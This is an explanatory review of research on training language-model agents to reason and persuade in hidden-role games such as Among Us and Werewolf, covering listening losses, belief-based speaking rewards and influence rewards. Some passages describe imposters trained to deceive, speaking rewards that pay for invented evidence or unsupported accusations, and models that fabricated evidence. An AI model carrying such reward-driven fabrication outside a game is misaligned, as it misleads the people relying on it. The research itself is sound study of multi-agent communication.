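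The distrusted accusers are more revealing. The study's averages imply that roughly two thirds of the villagers' accusations named a real werewolf, against about one in ten of the werewolves' accusations. With two werewolves among five other players, the average probability that a player is a werewolf is 0.4. An accusation should raise that to about 0.61 if the accuser is 90% likely to be a villager, but only to 0.44 if the accuser is 60% likely to be one. It should lower the probability to about 0.21 if the accuser is 80% likely to be a werewolf. Werewolves know who their teammates are and usually accuse somebody else, so their accusation is mild evidence that the accused is innocent.

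By this standard, the smaller models are clearly wrong to become more suspicious of the accused even when they think the accuser is a werewolf. Those with up to 4 billion parameters also become more trusting of the accuser, by 0.56 points if it really is a werewolf. Open-weight models with 30 billion or more parameters mostly ignore accusers they distrust. Only the six closed models, which include Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, clearly move in the other direction, though a werewolf who has earned their trust can still sway them. Yang and colleagues call this last test preliminary.

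Showing a model its earlier rating may also have anchored its answer, as they acknowledge, and a model that says it has changed its mind may not change its vote. Still, the results suggest what the listening loss has to correct in a small model. The loss penalises believing a liar, but only for the kinds of lies that appear in the training games. A listening-only policy trained only on the base model's discussions has had little chance to encounter a persuasive imposter.

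### Having a belief and acting on it

A separate program can weigh the sources instead of the language model. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave players in nine-player Werewolf a program that tracks the probability of every role. They did no training. After each claim, vote or death, the program adds a correction to the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), of each role. The correction is the product of the strength of the evidence, its direction and the credibility of its source.

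For example, three of the eight other players are werewolves, so suspicion of each starts at 0.375. An accusation of strength 1 would raise it to about 0.57 if the accuser's credibility is 0.8, but only to about 0.42 if their credibility is 0.2.

When all the players were shown these beliefs, the village side's win rate rose from 20.5% to 39% over 200 pairs of games with the same random seeds. The result changed in the village's favour in 58 pairs and against it in 21. The witch, a villager who can poison one player, also became more careful. Witches poisoned 29 players without the beliefs, including 22 on their own side, and 11 with the beliefs, including four on their own side.

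Better guesses about whom to suspect may not explain the players' wins, and Gao and colleagues don't claim that they do. The players' actions matched the program's top suspect only about 21% of the time. The village won 25.3% of games when only its side could see the beliefs, and 31.3% when only the werewolves could. With 150 games in each condition, that difference could be chance, but it isn't what we would expect if the benefit came from villagers guessing better. The werewolves already knew who the werewolves were, but the extra text in their prompts may have changed how they played in some way that helped the village.

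The program's top suspect was a werewolf 68.6% of the time, but that average includes the beliefs of werewolves, who know their teammates. When only villagers had access to the beliefs, the figure was 49.3%, compared with 37.5% for a random choice among eight players.

Telling players more firmly to act on the program's top suspect did not help. The share of actions that matched the program's choice rose only from 25% to 28%, and the village won 36.2% of games instead of 41.2%, a difference well within the margin of error for 80 games each. Often no suspect clearly stood out, so following the program would have meant acting confidently on a weak guess.

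Gao and colleagues' results show that a rise in wins doesn't prove that players identified their opponents better, and that a player given a belief may not use it. The results don't show that better beliefs are useless. The study tested one model, deepseek-chat, and the players without beliefs still had prompts written with a belief section in mind.

The listening loss closes part of this gap because it trains the player's own probability of voting for each suspect. Zhang and colleagues' reading task closes less of it because the model writes down its suspects separately from any vote. Neither listening signal rewards a player for telling the others what it has worked out.

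## Training speaking: rewarding a message for the beliefs it changes

Sarkar and colleagues teach listening with labels because each belief query has one right answer, which the program can use to check a crewmate's guess. They point out that there is no ground truth for an effective message, so they cannot teach speaking the same way.

The value of a message depends on what the listeners already know and whom they trust. Suppose Pink saw Green leave the room where the body lay. Telling the others helps if they don't know it yet, but if Yellow has just said the same thing, Pink might do better to say where Blue was at the time. The message could also fail because Yellow thinks Pink is the imposter. Sarkar and colleagues wanted a method that could train a model to speak without recordings of good human players to imitate.

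They therefore let the model talk, measure how each message changes the crewmates' beliefs, and use reinforcement learning to make helpful messages more likely. They measure these beliefs with the same queries they use to compute the listening loss.

### The change in belief

At each query, the program adds up the probabilities that the living crewmates give to the true imposter:

Bₜ = Σₖ πᵏ(q | τₜᵏ)

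The sum runs over every living crewmate k, q is a vote for the true imposter, and τₜᵏ is that crewmate's history so far. The crewmate who has just spoken then receives the speaking reward:

rₜ = Bₜ − Bₜ′

Here t′ is the time of the previous query, just before the message. The table shows an example with three crewmates and Green as the imposter.

| Time of query | Yellow's belief | Pink's belief | Blue's belief | B | Change |
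|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discussion | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | – |
| After Pink accuses Green | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 | +0.5 |
| After Green accuses Pink | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 | −0.3 |

Pink gets a reward of 0.5 for its accusation. Green's counter-accusation scores −0.3, but Green is an imposter, and Sarkar and colleagues reverse the sign when they train imposters, so Green's reward is 0.3.

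Since a belief is the probability of a vote, B is the number of crewmate votes the imposter would get on average if everyone voted immediately. Pink's message adds half a vote to that average and raises the chance that at least two of the three crewmates vote for Green from 21% to 45%. Green's reply then lowers that chance to 30%.

Rewards based on probabilities are much less noisy than rewards based on game results. Suppose Pink's message raises Yellow's chance of voting for Green from 1/3 to 1/2. The speaking reward gives Pink 0.17 immediately, whereas detecting the message's effect from outcome rewards would take hundreds of games. Rewarding Pink for Yellow's later vote would bring back some of the noise.

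The speaking reward also counts small changes in belief. Suppose a faint signal raises a crewmate's suspicion of Blue from 0.40 to 0.42, but the crewmate still votes for Red. A speaker rewarded only for changing the vote would get nothing. With the speaking reward, the speaker gains 0.02 if Blue is guilty and loses 0.02 if Red is, which encourages more accurate signals.

A message can earn reward without accusing anyone. If Yellow suspects Blue with probability 0.4, and Pink and Green with probability 0.3 each, an alibi for Blue might reduce Yellow's suspicion of Blue to 0.1. If the rest is split equally between Pink and Green, suspicion of Green rises from 0.3 to 0.45, and the alibi earns 0.15 from Yellow alone.

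Training adds the speaking reward, multiplied by a weight, to the rewards for winning and completing tasks. The reward applies to the whole message, so the algorithm has to learn from many messages which words changed the listeners' beliefs.

### Adding up a discussion

Each message starts from the value of B that the previous message left behind. Without discounting, the changes over a discussion therefore add up to its net change in B:

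(B₁ − B₀) + (B₂ − B₁) + … + (Bₙ − Bₙ₋₁) = Bₙ − B₀

In the example, 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which is also 1.1 − 0.9. The two differences are equal because nobody dies or leaves during a discussion, so B always covers the same crewmates. The total also excludes anything the crewmates learned while walking around the map, because the program queries them again before anyone speaks.

Talking more therefore cannot increase the total reward by itself. Three crewmates who start at a combined 0.9 can gain at most 2.1 between them, however many messages they send. If one of them misleads the others and then undoes the damage, its two rewards cancel. Discounting makes the sum inexact. If each message counted for 10% less than the one before, the rewards in the example would add up to 0.23.

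The total doesn't determine how much credit each speaker deserves. If Pink and Blue both saw Green leave the room, whoever reports it first gets the whole rise in B, and the other gets almost nothing for the same information. When two facts are useful only together, the second speaker gets the credit instead. Suppose Pink says that the victim was still alive when Pink left the room, and nobody's opinion changes. Blue then says that it saw Green go in a moment later, B jumps, and Blue gets all the reward. The game shuffles the speaking order, which spreads the credit more fairly over many games but leaves it uneven in any single game.

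The speaking reward also ignores the replies a message provokes. Pink's reward stays at 0.5 even if its accusation provoked the reply that lowered B by 0.3. A more careful accusation that raised B by only 0.4 but left Green with no good reply would have been better for the team, yet it would have earned Pink a smaller speaking reward. Only the reward for winning, which is much noisier, could correct this.

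Equal gains in B can also differ in usefulness. Beliefs of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 have the same sum as beliefs of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.2, but the chance that at least two crewmates vote for the imposter is 45% in the first case and 36% in the second. The reward is the same in both cases, although a vote usually depends on convincing several people.

### What the reward depends on

The speaking reward measures how a particular group of listeners reacted, so it is only as reliable as their judgement. If they ignore every message, the reward is always zero and the speaker learns nothing. If they believe anyone who names a suspect, an accusation without evidence gets the same reward as one with it. Sarkar and colleagues found that naming a player generally made others more likely to vote against that player. In one of their sample discussions, two crewmates keep repeating that Green is the imposter without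 giving a reason, and the group votes Green out. Invented evidence can also be rewarded, as long as it makes the others more likely to suspect the real imposter.

Sarkar and colleagues therefore train listening as well. The listening loss trains the crewmates' beliefs to match the true roles, so the reward doesn't depend on a language model grading its own messages, as it does in methods they contrast with their own. They argue that this lets them use smaller models.

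Better listeners should also reduce the reward for some uninformative messages. If Pink says it is innocent and Yellow believes it, Yellow becomes more suspicious of the remaining players, including Green, the imposter. Pink then earns a reward even though it said nothing about the murder. But imposters can also claim to be innocent, so a listener trained on enough of these claims should learn to give them little weight.

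The paper's introduction describes a reward for changing what the *other* crewmates believe, but the printed formula sums over all living crewmates, including the speaker. In the example, Pink's own suspicion of Green rose from 0.4 to 0.5, which accounts for a fifth of Pink's reward. This can happen because the model's own message becomes part of its history, and putting a suspicion into words may strengthen it. The increase could still help the team, since Pink also votes, but it doesn't measure how well Pink informed anyone else. When only two crewmates are left, the speaker's belief is one of the two in the sum.

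Like the listening loss, the speaking reward requires the true imposter's identity. It also requires every crewmate's probabilities, which the program can read from copies of a model but not from a human listener.

Sarkar and colleagues describe the reward as modelling the causal effect of a message. However, it compares the crewmates' beliefs before and after Pink speaks, rather than comparing the effect of Pink's message with that of silence or another message. If Pink stayed silent, the others might become suspicious and B might fall from 0.9 to 0.7, whereas saying "I don't know" might keep B at 0.9. That message would earn zero, although it left B 0.2 higher than silence would have. Similarly, if almost any sentence from Pink would have raised B by 0.3, only 0.2 of the 0.5 Pink earned came from its choice of words.

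This doesn't affect which message is best at a given moment. The earlier value of B is the same whatever Pink says, so the message with the highest reward is also the one that leaves B highest. PPO also compares each reward with a predicted reward, which removes part of the reward any message would have earned. The difference matters more to someone using the scores to judge how much a player contributed.

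### Rewarding any influence at all

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did compare an agent's behaviour with alternatives. Their agents get an extra reward for having an effect on what other agents do. For each pair of agents, the influence of agent k on agent j is:

c = D(p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ Σ p(aⱼ | ã, sⱼ) p(ã | sⱼ))

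The first distribution gives the probabilities of j's next action, given j's situation sⱼ and what k actually did. The second averages these probabilities over the actions ã that k might have taken instead, weighted by how likely each one was. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two distributions differ. It is zero if j would have behaved the same way regardless of what k did.

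For example, suppose Yellow suspects only Green and Blue. Averaged over everything Pink might say, Yellow would vote for each with probability 0.5. If Pink's accusation raises the probability for Green to 0.8, its influence is 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If it instead raises the probability for Blue to 0.8, its influence is the same. If Green is the imposter and Yellow's belief in Green's guilt started at 0.5, the speaking reward would be +0.3 for the first message and −0.3 for the second. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) similarly describes the influence reward as a reward for affecting others' actions, regardless of whether this benefits anyone.

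Jaques and colleagues argue that messages that influence a listener will tend to be useful to it. The listener can ignore messages and learns only from its own reward in the game, so it should react only to messages that help it. They tested this in *Cleanup* and *Harvest*, two games in which agents gather apples and can gain in the short run by acting selfishly. Groups whose speakers earned the influence reward gathered more apples for most of the training. In *Cleanup*, groups did best when the part of the network that chose messages received no reward for apples. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that were more open to influence tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in *Cleanup* and 0.34 in *Harvest*.

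This argument is weaker in a hidden-role game. Jaques and colleagues note that a speaker who lied would lose influence over time because their agents interact repeatedly, and that this might not hold in one-off interactions. A game of *Among Us* has only a few meetings, and the impostor benefits when the listeners are wrong. An honest crewmate would also receive their influence reward for convincing everyone of its own mistaken belief.

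Eccles and colleagues found that rewarding a speaker for influence can fail even when the speaker and listener have no conflict of interest. In one of their tasks, a speaker and a listener each see a handwritten digit. The speaker sends one of 20 symbols, and the listener has to give the sum of the two digits. In 50 runs with an influence reward for the speaker, the pair never learned to communicate usefully. They suggest that, if the listener responds to symbols in a fixed way, the same symbol is the most influential whatever digit the speaker sees, so the speaker can maximise its influence without telling the listener anything about its digit.

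The speaking reward gives a crewmate more reason to use its evidence than the influence reward does. Accusing Green is rewarded when Green is guilty and penalized when Blue is, so a crewmate who always accuses Green will do badly over many games. Unlike the influence reward, however, the speaking reward can only be computed with the correct answer. Jaques and colleagues had agents estimate their own influence using learned models of one another, so training no longer needed access to the other agents' networks.

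### Checking that a message has an effect

Lowe and colleagues define positive signalling as an agent sending messages that depend statistically on what it observes or does. They define positive listening as an agent behaving differently after some message than it would after no message. Eccles and colleagues encouraged the first with a training term for the speaker and the second with a separate term for the listener. In the digit task, the speaker's term alone led to useful communication in 98% of runs and the listener's term alone in 88%. With both terms, all 50 runs succeeded.

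If a message changes another crewmate's belief, that is evidence that the crewmate is listening. To show signalling, a speaker must vary what it says with what it has seen. A positive speaking reward averaged over games with different imposters suggests signalling but does not prove it, because a speaker could earn the same reward every time by protesting its innocence.

Even positive listening doesn't require a listener to understand much. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls it "a relatively weak demand". *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, uses the term more broadly, to include a listener who considers a message and rejects it. Rejecting the message is often the right response to an imposter, although a belief query might show no change.

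Lowe and colleagues studied agents that exchanged symbols before choosing actions in simple payoff games. The agents' symbols were linked to their own actions but had no effect on their partners. To find out why this link arose, the researchers replaced the symbols each agent received from its partner with random ones. The link was about as strong as before, at 0.198 compared with 0.202 with real messages in the smallest games. The messages' usefulness could not explain the link, since no agent received them.

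This happened because one network chose both the action and the symbol. Its internal representation already grouped situations by the action to take, and the symbols followed the same grouping. When separate networks chose actions and symbols, the link between the two fell to 0.028. The crewmates in *Among Us* also use a single network to talk and vote. A crewmate might therefore name the player it is about to vote for without influencing the others, and a reader of the transcript could easily mistake this for successful persuasion.

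A better test is to change a message and see what the listener does. Eccles and colleagues did this in a game where one agent could see treasure in a set of tunnels but only its partner could reach it. Partway through the game, they replaced all the messages with the symbol most strongly associated with a particular tunnel. In a typical trained pair, the partner reached that tunnel after 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when the messages were unchanged. In the best pair, it took 41 steps instead of 85.

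Deleting messages is a less reliable version of this test. Lowe and colleagues warn that a network may play worse because blank messages are unlike anything it saw in training, even if the real ones carried no useful information. They recommend replacing messages with other possible ones instead, and training agents from scratch with and without the channel to measure how much it improves play overall.

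In an *Among Us* meeting, the program could save the game just before Pink says that it saw Green leaving the room, then continue from that point with different messages. Replacing Pink's report with a remark about its tasks would measure the effect of the accusation compared with ordinary talk. Replacing it with only "Green is the imposter" would show how much the evidence added. The program could query the crewmates' beliefs immediately after each message, or it could run the rest of the discussion and the vote many times. Running the full discussion would also capture Green's replies, which Pink's speaking reward leaves out.

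Sarkar and colleagues do not report a test of this kind. Their finding that named players attract more votes fits the idea that accusations persuade, but crewmates may also tend to name players the others already suspect.

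## What happens when listening and speaking are trained together

A crewmate that has only learned to listen has no reason to share what it works out, and a speaking reward teaches little if the other crewmates judge messages badly. Sarkar and colleagues therefore combine both signals with the reward for winning in a single loss:

L = L(outcome) + λ₁ L(listening) − λ₂ R(speaking)

The outcome term covers winning, completing tasks and the penalty for departing from the base model. L(listening) is the sum of the listening losses from all the belief queries, and R(speaking) is the sum of the discounted speaking rewards. R(speaking) is subtracted because training lowers the loss but should raise the reward. The weights λ₁ and λ₂, set to 3.0 and 1.0 in the full method, control how strongly each signal counts.

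Suppose Pink accuses Green, the imposter. The three crewmates' beliefs in Green's guilt rise to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, which gives Pink a reward of 0.5. The queries after the message produce listening losses of 0.69, 0.69 and 0.92, which total 2.30. Without discounting, this moment contributes 3.0 × 2.30 − 1.0 × 0.5 = 6.4 to the loss. Training can reduce that figure by making the crewmates more suspicious of Green when they hear the same accusation, or by making Pink more likely to accuse Green in a similar position.

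The two signals may also strengthen each other. The listening-only policy learned from the base model's unfocused messages, whereas crewmates trained with the combined loss learn from their own discussions. As they share more evidence, they get more practice at interpreting it, and their improved interpretation makes the speaking reward a better measure of whether a message helped.

### Most of the gain comes with listening

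Sarkar and colleagues trained crewmates with different parts of the loss and compared their win rates to see what each part contributes. The standard game had a 2 × 2 grid of rooms, five players and four tasks per crewmate. The imposter and one of the four crewmates always used the listening-only policy, so only the other three crewmates differed between versions. They trained each version three times with different random seeds.

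The paper shows most of the win rates only in plots, but its text gives their order and rough size. Untrained crewmates won less than 20% of games with either the 1.5-billion-parameter model or the 7-billion-parameter one, which did slightly better. The full method won about twice as often as outcome training alone ("nearly" twice, according to the Sarkar and colleagues poster) and more than three times as often as the untrained larger model. Outcome training alone must therefore have won at least roughly one and a half times as often as that larger model.

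Listening-only training was an effective baseline. Combining it with the outcome reward raised the win rate sharply, above what either achieved alone. Adding the speaking reward raised it relatively little further, so most of the doubling in win rate came with the listening loss.

Better votes could explain much of this. Suppose three crewmates and the imposter vote, each crewmate independently picks the imposter with the same probability, and all other votes are random. If the crewmates guess at random among the three other players, the imposter is voted out 19% of the time. If each is right 62% of the time, as the 1.5-billion-parameter listener was on random play, the imposter is voted out 53% of the time.

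The comparison may even overstate what the speaking reward adds. Sarkar and colleagues used a listening weight of 3.0 with the speaking reward but only 0.1 without it, because they found that this weight had a large effect on stability. Some or all of the small improvement could therefore have come from the listening signal, which was 30 times as strong in the full version.

Discussion still matters. If only Pink saw Green commit the murder, and Pink votes for Green while the others vote at random, the group ejects Green 41% of the time. If Pink's report raises Yellow's and Blue's chance of voting for Green from 1/3 to 0.6, that rises to 68%. But the crewmates already made some such reports without a speaking reward. Their messages were coherent and often named the player they currently suspected, so Sarkar and colleagues concluded that better listening indirectly improves speaking.

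The paper doesn't test how this happens, but the model's design suggests an explanation. The same network votes and writes messages, using one compressed summary of the game for both. To vote for Green because Green walked away from the body, the model has to keep that observation in its summary, where it is also available for the next message. Lowe and colleagues found a similar link between actions and messages in much smaller networks.

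Better listeners also make the outcome reward more useful for training speech. When crewmates respond sensibly to evidence, a helpful message changes more votes and leads to more wins. The game's result is then a better indication of whether the message helped, and the speaking reward adds less to training.

The choice of imposter may have reduced its effect further, because the listening-only policy that played the imposter had never learned to avoid witnesses. If several crewmates already know who the murderer is, a good speaker has less to add.

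### Other maps and larger crews

The versions ranked in broadly the same order when Sarkar and colleagues changed the map, the number of tasks and the number of players. The crewmates had trained with five players and three to five tasks each, but the tests included games with four or six players and with two or six tasks. Two of the five map layouts, a 2 × 1 grid and a 3 × 2 grid, were also new to the crewmates.

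The layout had little effect, though smaller maps were generally easier because it is harder for an imposter to kill unseen. Every version won less often when there were more tasks. This fits the earlier suspicion that the outcome-trained model wins many of its games by finishing tasks, but it doesn't show how many wins came that way.

Extra crewmates helped a great deal because the crew could survive more losses. With four players, the first murder leaves two crewmates and the imposter, so voting out a crewmate loses the game immediately. With five players, the same mistake leaves two crewmates, who lose at the next murder unless they finish their tasks first. With six players, two crewmates are still left to vote again after a wrong vote and a second murder.

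None of the new settings produced a surprising drop in performance. However, they were only slightly outside the training range, and the rules and the way the program described the game stayed the same. The crewmates had learned something that applied to more than one map, but the test does not show that they could play a different social deduction game.

### Accusations and reports

The fully trained crewmates talked about the murder much more than the base model did. They often accused the imposter directly or mentioned it by name. In one discussion on Sarkar and colleagues' project page, a crewmate explained its accusation: "I believe Player 3 is a fraud because they are not answering anyone's questions." Player 3, the imposter, had just refused to contribute, and the group voted it out.

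In other messages, crewmates reported what they had seen on the map. A crewmate might say, "Player Green is leaving Room (0,1)", when the body was in that room. This gives the others a reason to accuse Green, though the crewmate hasn't done so. Nobody had shown the model examples of players using evidence this way. But all the trained versions also learned to predict the game's next observation, which probably helped them write messages that resembled observations.

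Reports didn't always persuade other players. In another sample, the only survivors are Pink, Red and the imposter, Purple. Pink wrongly accuses Red, and Purple joins in. Red says it saw Purple leaving a room, though not the one where the body was. Each player then receives one vote, so nobody is voted out.

The listeners sometimes seemed to respond more to which player a message named than to what it said about them. In a sample on Sarkar and colleagues' project page, a crewmate says that Players 4 and 0 are both innocent, then votes against Player 4, who was the imposter. Sarkar and colleagues take this as a sign that even a positive message can increase suspicion of the player it names. An earlier message had already accused Player 4, so this one discussion cannot show whether the positive message had that effect. If positive messages do raise suspicion, a crewmate who tried to clear an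 innocent player could end up harming them.

Accusing and reporting are ordinary ways of playing *Among Us*, but strikingly, they appeared here without human games to imitate. Sarkar and colleagues don't count how often each occurred, and they compare the full method's messages only with the base model's. The speaking reward may have encouraged both behaviours, but crewmates trained without it also shared their suspicions. The models also invented some of the evidence they gave.

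### Asking a model to do both

Before any joint training, Zhang and colleagues combined the two skills more simply, by asking for them in the prompt. In the reading prompt, they told the village side in Werewolf to keep explicit beliefs about hidden roles. In the influence prompt, they told it to decide what effect each message should have on the other players. They kept the rules, opponents and sampling settings the same in every condition.

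The table gives the village's win rate.

| Model | Neither | Reading only | Influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 16% | 17% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 12% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 19% | 21% | 21.5% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 18% | 16% | 19% |

Qwen3-4B did worse when prompted to influence the other players without first being prompted to work out whom to suspect. It won almost three times as often with both prompts as with the influence prompt alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that influence can help a group act together on a mistaken suspicion.

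Adding the influence prompt to the reading prompt improved models by one to seven percentage points. Qwen2.5-14B was the only model that got most of its gain from the influence prompt. This resembles the pattern in *Among Us*, where the speaking reward added little benefit beyond the listening loss, although here the prompts did not change the models' weights.

The smaller differences may be noise. Zhang and colleagues don't say how many games each figure covers. Even with 200 games per condition, chance could easily produce a gap of five points, which is larger than GLM-4-9B's total gain and equal to DeepSeek-7B's. The influence prompt on its own also helped Qwen2.5-7B, so the cautionary result from Qwen3-4B does not apply to every model.

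### Training a whole side

Zhang and colleagues then trained one model to play every member of a side. Each player still received only its own role and observations, but all of them shared the same weights. One game could therefore provide training examples from several positions at once. The reward was:

R = λ₁ R(reading) + λ₂ R(influence) + λ₃ R(events) − λ₄ P(format) − λ₅ P(leak)

At certain points, players wrote down whom they suspected, and the reading reward was the average accuracy of these answers. For the influence reward, a player recorded what it wanted a message to achieve, such as getting the group to vote for a particular suspect. The program then checked whether the others' later decisions matched this goal. For the village side in Werewolf, it checked whether the others followed the player towards voting out a werewolf.

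R(events) covers useful steps such as removing an opponent, protecting a teammate or choosing a good team for a mission. The two penalties apply when a player answers in an invalid format or publicly reveals information that the rules require it to keep secret. The reward excludes winning because it gave a sparse and unstable signal in preliminary runs. Zhang and colleagues recorded wins separately to test whether the other rewards led to better play.

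This influence reward uses the votes that players cast and averages the result over a whole game, whereas the speaking reward in *Among Us* uses the change in players' voting probabilities. The algorithm, GRPO, then compares games with one another, so a useful message in a game that scores badly overall can still become less likely, as it can when winning is the only reward.

The influence reward also doesn't measure whether a message changed anyone's mind, because it doesn't compare votes with and without the message. Many of the other players run the same trained model as the speaker, so they may vote for the speaker's suspect because they reached the same conclusion themselves.

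All three games showed large improvements during training. The figures are approximate.

| Game | Win rate | Reading score | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-player Werewolf | 0.25 to nearly 1.0 | 0.05 to 0.70 | 0.10 to above 0.60 |
| Nine-player Werewolf | 0.10 to 0.95–1.00 | Rose early, then uneven | Rose to 0.70 |
| Avalon | Near 0 to 0.65–0.75 | Rose to 0.85–0.90 | Rose to nearly 1.0 |

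The starting score of 0.05 for reading in six-player Werewolf is suspiciously low. If two of the other five players are werewolves, naming two players at random would score 0.4 on average, and untrained models scored between 0.29 and 0.47 on the separate Werewolf reading task. This suggests that the model often gave no usable answer at first. Some of the early improvement may have come from learning the required answer format, although that alone is unlikely to explain a win rate close to 1.

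These results look far better than those from outcome rewards, where the Werewolf reward ended at 0.38 after a brief peak. But the earlier experiment trained one player and this one trained a whole side, which can win much more often by improving together than one improved player can among fixed teammates. Zhang and colleagues report no full set of runs that trained a whole side on wins alone, so their results don't separate the effect of the new reward from the effect of training more players.

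They also don't train a side with only the reading reward or only the influence reward, so their joint training doesn't separate the two skills. Their prompt experiment does, but it involves no training. The *Among Us* experiment remains the more direct test of what each signal adds, despite its unequal weights.

Opponents stayed fixed throughout. The trained side could keep adapting to their habits, while they could not respond to its new tactics.

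### Unfamiliar opponents

To test for this, Zhang and colleagues had the trained village side of nine-player Werewolf play 100 games against each of nine models that had not been its immediate training opponent. In the table, "votes following" is the share of cases in which other players voted as the speaker intended.

| Werewolves' model | Village wins | Werewolves voted out | Reading score | Votes following |
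|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96% | 90.8% | 0.638 | 0.725 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 94% | 84.7% | 0.643 | 0.625 |
| Qwen-Plus | 91% | 78.0% | 0.572 | 0.594 |
| GLM-4-9B | 90% | 80.9% | 0.599 | 0.678 |
| Qwen-Max | 90% | 85.0% | 0.606 | 0.620 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87% | 78.7% | 0.577 | 0.708 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 87% | 78.5% | 0.596 | 0.715 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 81% | 68.9% | 0.554 | 0.593 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 72% | 62.1% | 0.523 | 0.583 |

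The trained village side won most of its games against each of the nine opponents, so it had learned more than how to beat one model. But seven of the nine belong to the Qwen family, so the opponents are less varied than their number suggests. The lowest win rate came against Kimi-K2.5, one of the two from outside that family. Zhang and colleagues don't report how the village side did against these opponents before training, so the table shows how strong the trained side was but not how much it had improved against each.

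Across the nine opponents, the village's win rate correlated more strongly with the reading score (0.91) than with the share of votes that followed the speakers' intentions (0.49). For example, the village won more often against Qwen3.7-Max than against Qwen-Turbo, even though fewer votes went as the speakers intended. One likely reason is that moving votes only helps when the speaker has chosen the right suspect. But nine opponents are too few to establish a rule, and an opponent that hides badly makes both reading and winning easier.

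In these games, the trained model played every villager, so it never had to cooperate with an unfamiliar teammate. Some of its success could therefore depend on habits that only copies of the same model share. In a study by He and colleagues, training a whole team worked well on familiar games but transferred less well to new games than training one player alongside frozen teammates.

### Blinded ratings

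Zhang and colleagues also asked evaluators to rate complete games from 1 to 5, because wins don't show whether the villagers reasoned well. The evaluators saw everyone's role, the public discussion and votes, and the villagers' private beliefs and intentions. They did not know whether the villagers used the original or the trained model, and they were told not to give a high score merely because the village won.

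The overall rating rose from 1.43 to 2.52. The scores rose from 1.35 to 2.25 for reading, from 1.54 to 2.70 for influence and coordination, and from 1.21 to 2.38 for sound strategy. But all the trained model's averages were below the middle of the scale. In 74 pairs of games with the same game identifier and opponent, the trained model's overall rating was higher in 42, tied in 25 and lower in seven.

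The games barely became more human-like, and the rise from 1.64 to 2.00 was not statistically significant in the paired test. Trained players still repeated accusations and changed their suspicions abruptly.

The paper doesn't make clear how many of these ratings came from people. It says that invited human participants gave all 178, but it also mentions a "scalable evaluator". It repeats the analysis without games against Qwen3.7-Plus because that opponent overlapped with the evaluator's model family. This exclusion makes sense only if a model did some of the rating. The scalable evaluation covers the 74 pairs, or 148 games, so with one rating per game, only 30 ratings would have come from people. The trained model was still preferred after the exclusion, but that result may rest largely on a language model's ratings.

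### The same roles with and without discussion

None of these experiments compares the same trained players with and without discussion. Huang and Xiao did compare their note-writing agents this way in Mafia. They gave the talking and silent groups the same role assignments so that neither group could gain an advantage from its roles.

Simultaneous statements helped the majority in all nine tested combinations of group size and mafia size. Depending on the combination, discussion made the odds that a day's vote would remove a mafia member about 1.4 to 2.9 times as high. The advantage was already present in the first games, before the agents had any notes, so discussion can be valuable even when the agents haven't been trained to discuss.

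The first games also show one source of the advantage. Citizens began 91% of their statements by declaring that they were citizens, while mafia members did so in only 30% of theirs, so staying quiet about one's role was suspicious. In 23 first games, the opening vote removed a mafia member 13 times, compared with 4.3 expected by chance.

The agents soon lost this advantage. After one or two rounds of rewriting their notes, citizens claimed their role only 21% of the time, and the rate later settled at 13%. The first vote became little better than chance. Citizens who claimed their role were also more likely to die the next night, so claiming helped the group but may have endangered the player. Huang and Xiao did not test whether this caused the drop in claims.

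Groups with experience could even do worse than groups with none. In 40 games with 16 players, agents with blank notes won 31 times as the majority. All six groups that used notes from 60 generations of play identified mafia members less well than the agents with blank notes, and the difference was clear for five of them. Repeated play and full knowledge of the results were therefore not enough to preserve a useful way of talking. These agents received no score for individual messages, so the result does not show that a speaking reward would have the same problem.

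When agents took turns, a mafia member almost never claimed to be a citizen if nobody else had, but did so 39% of the time after hearing three others make the claim. The first speaker, usually a citizen, was 1.66 times as likely to lose the vote as a player in a random position. Crewmates in Sarkar and colleagues' version of *Among Us* also speak in turn, so an imposter can copy them too. But unlike the citizens in Mafia, crewmates can report what they saw on the map.

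## Keeping the discussion in natural language

A speaking reward measures how far a message changes the crewmates' beliefs, so nonsense gets the same reward as a sentence if both change those beliefs equally. Sarkar and colleagues found that discussions tended to degenerate unless training specifically prevented it. Some crewmates produced random tokens, while others stopped talking or used the codes for moves such as "go north" instead of words.

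### The cost of an unlikely word

When the weight of the KL penalty was too low, all the models trained by reinforcement learning produced random tokens. After a few rounds of training, they stopped writing in English and stopped improving at the game.

The KL penalty compares the trained model with the base model each time it picks a token. Instead of the reward alone, training maximises

rₜ − λ log(π(aₜ | τₜ) / π₀(aₜ | τₜ))

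Here π is the trained model, π₀ is the base model, and λ is the weight, which Sarkar and colleagues set to 0.05. Their printed equation has the opposite sign, which would reward departures from the base model, so this version reverses the sign to penalize them. The average of the logarithm over the trained model's own choices is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the penalty its name.

Suppose a crewmate has written "I saw Player" and only two tokens can follow, "Green" and a meaningless "qx". The base model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, but training has moved both to 0.5. Choosing "qx" now lowers the reward by 0.05 × log(0.5/0.01), or 0.20, and choosing "Green" raises it by 0.03. The average reduction is 0.08. A message with 20 such choices would lower the reward by 1.6 on average, which is most of the difference of 2 between winning and losing.

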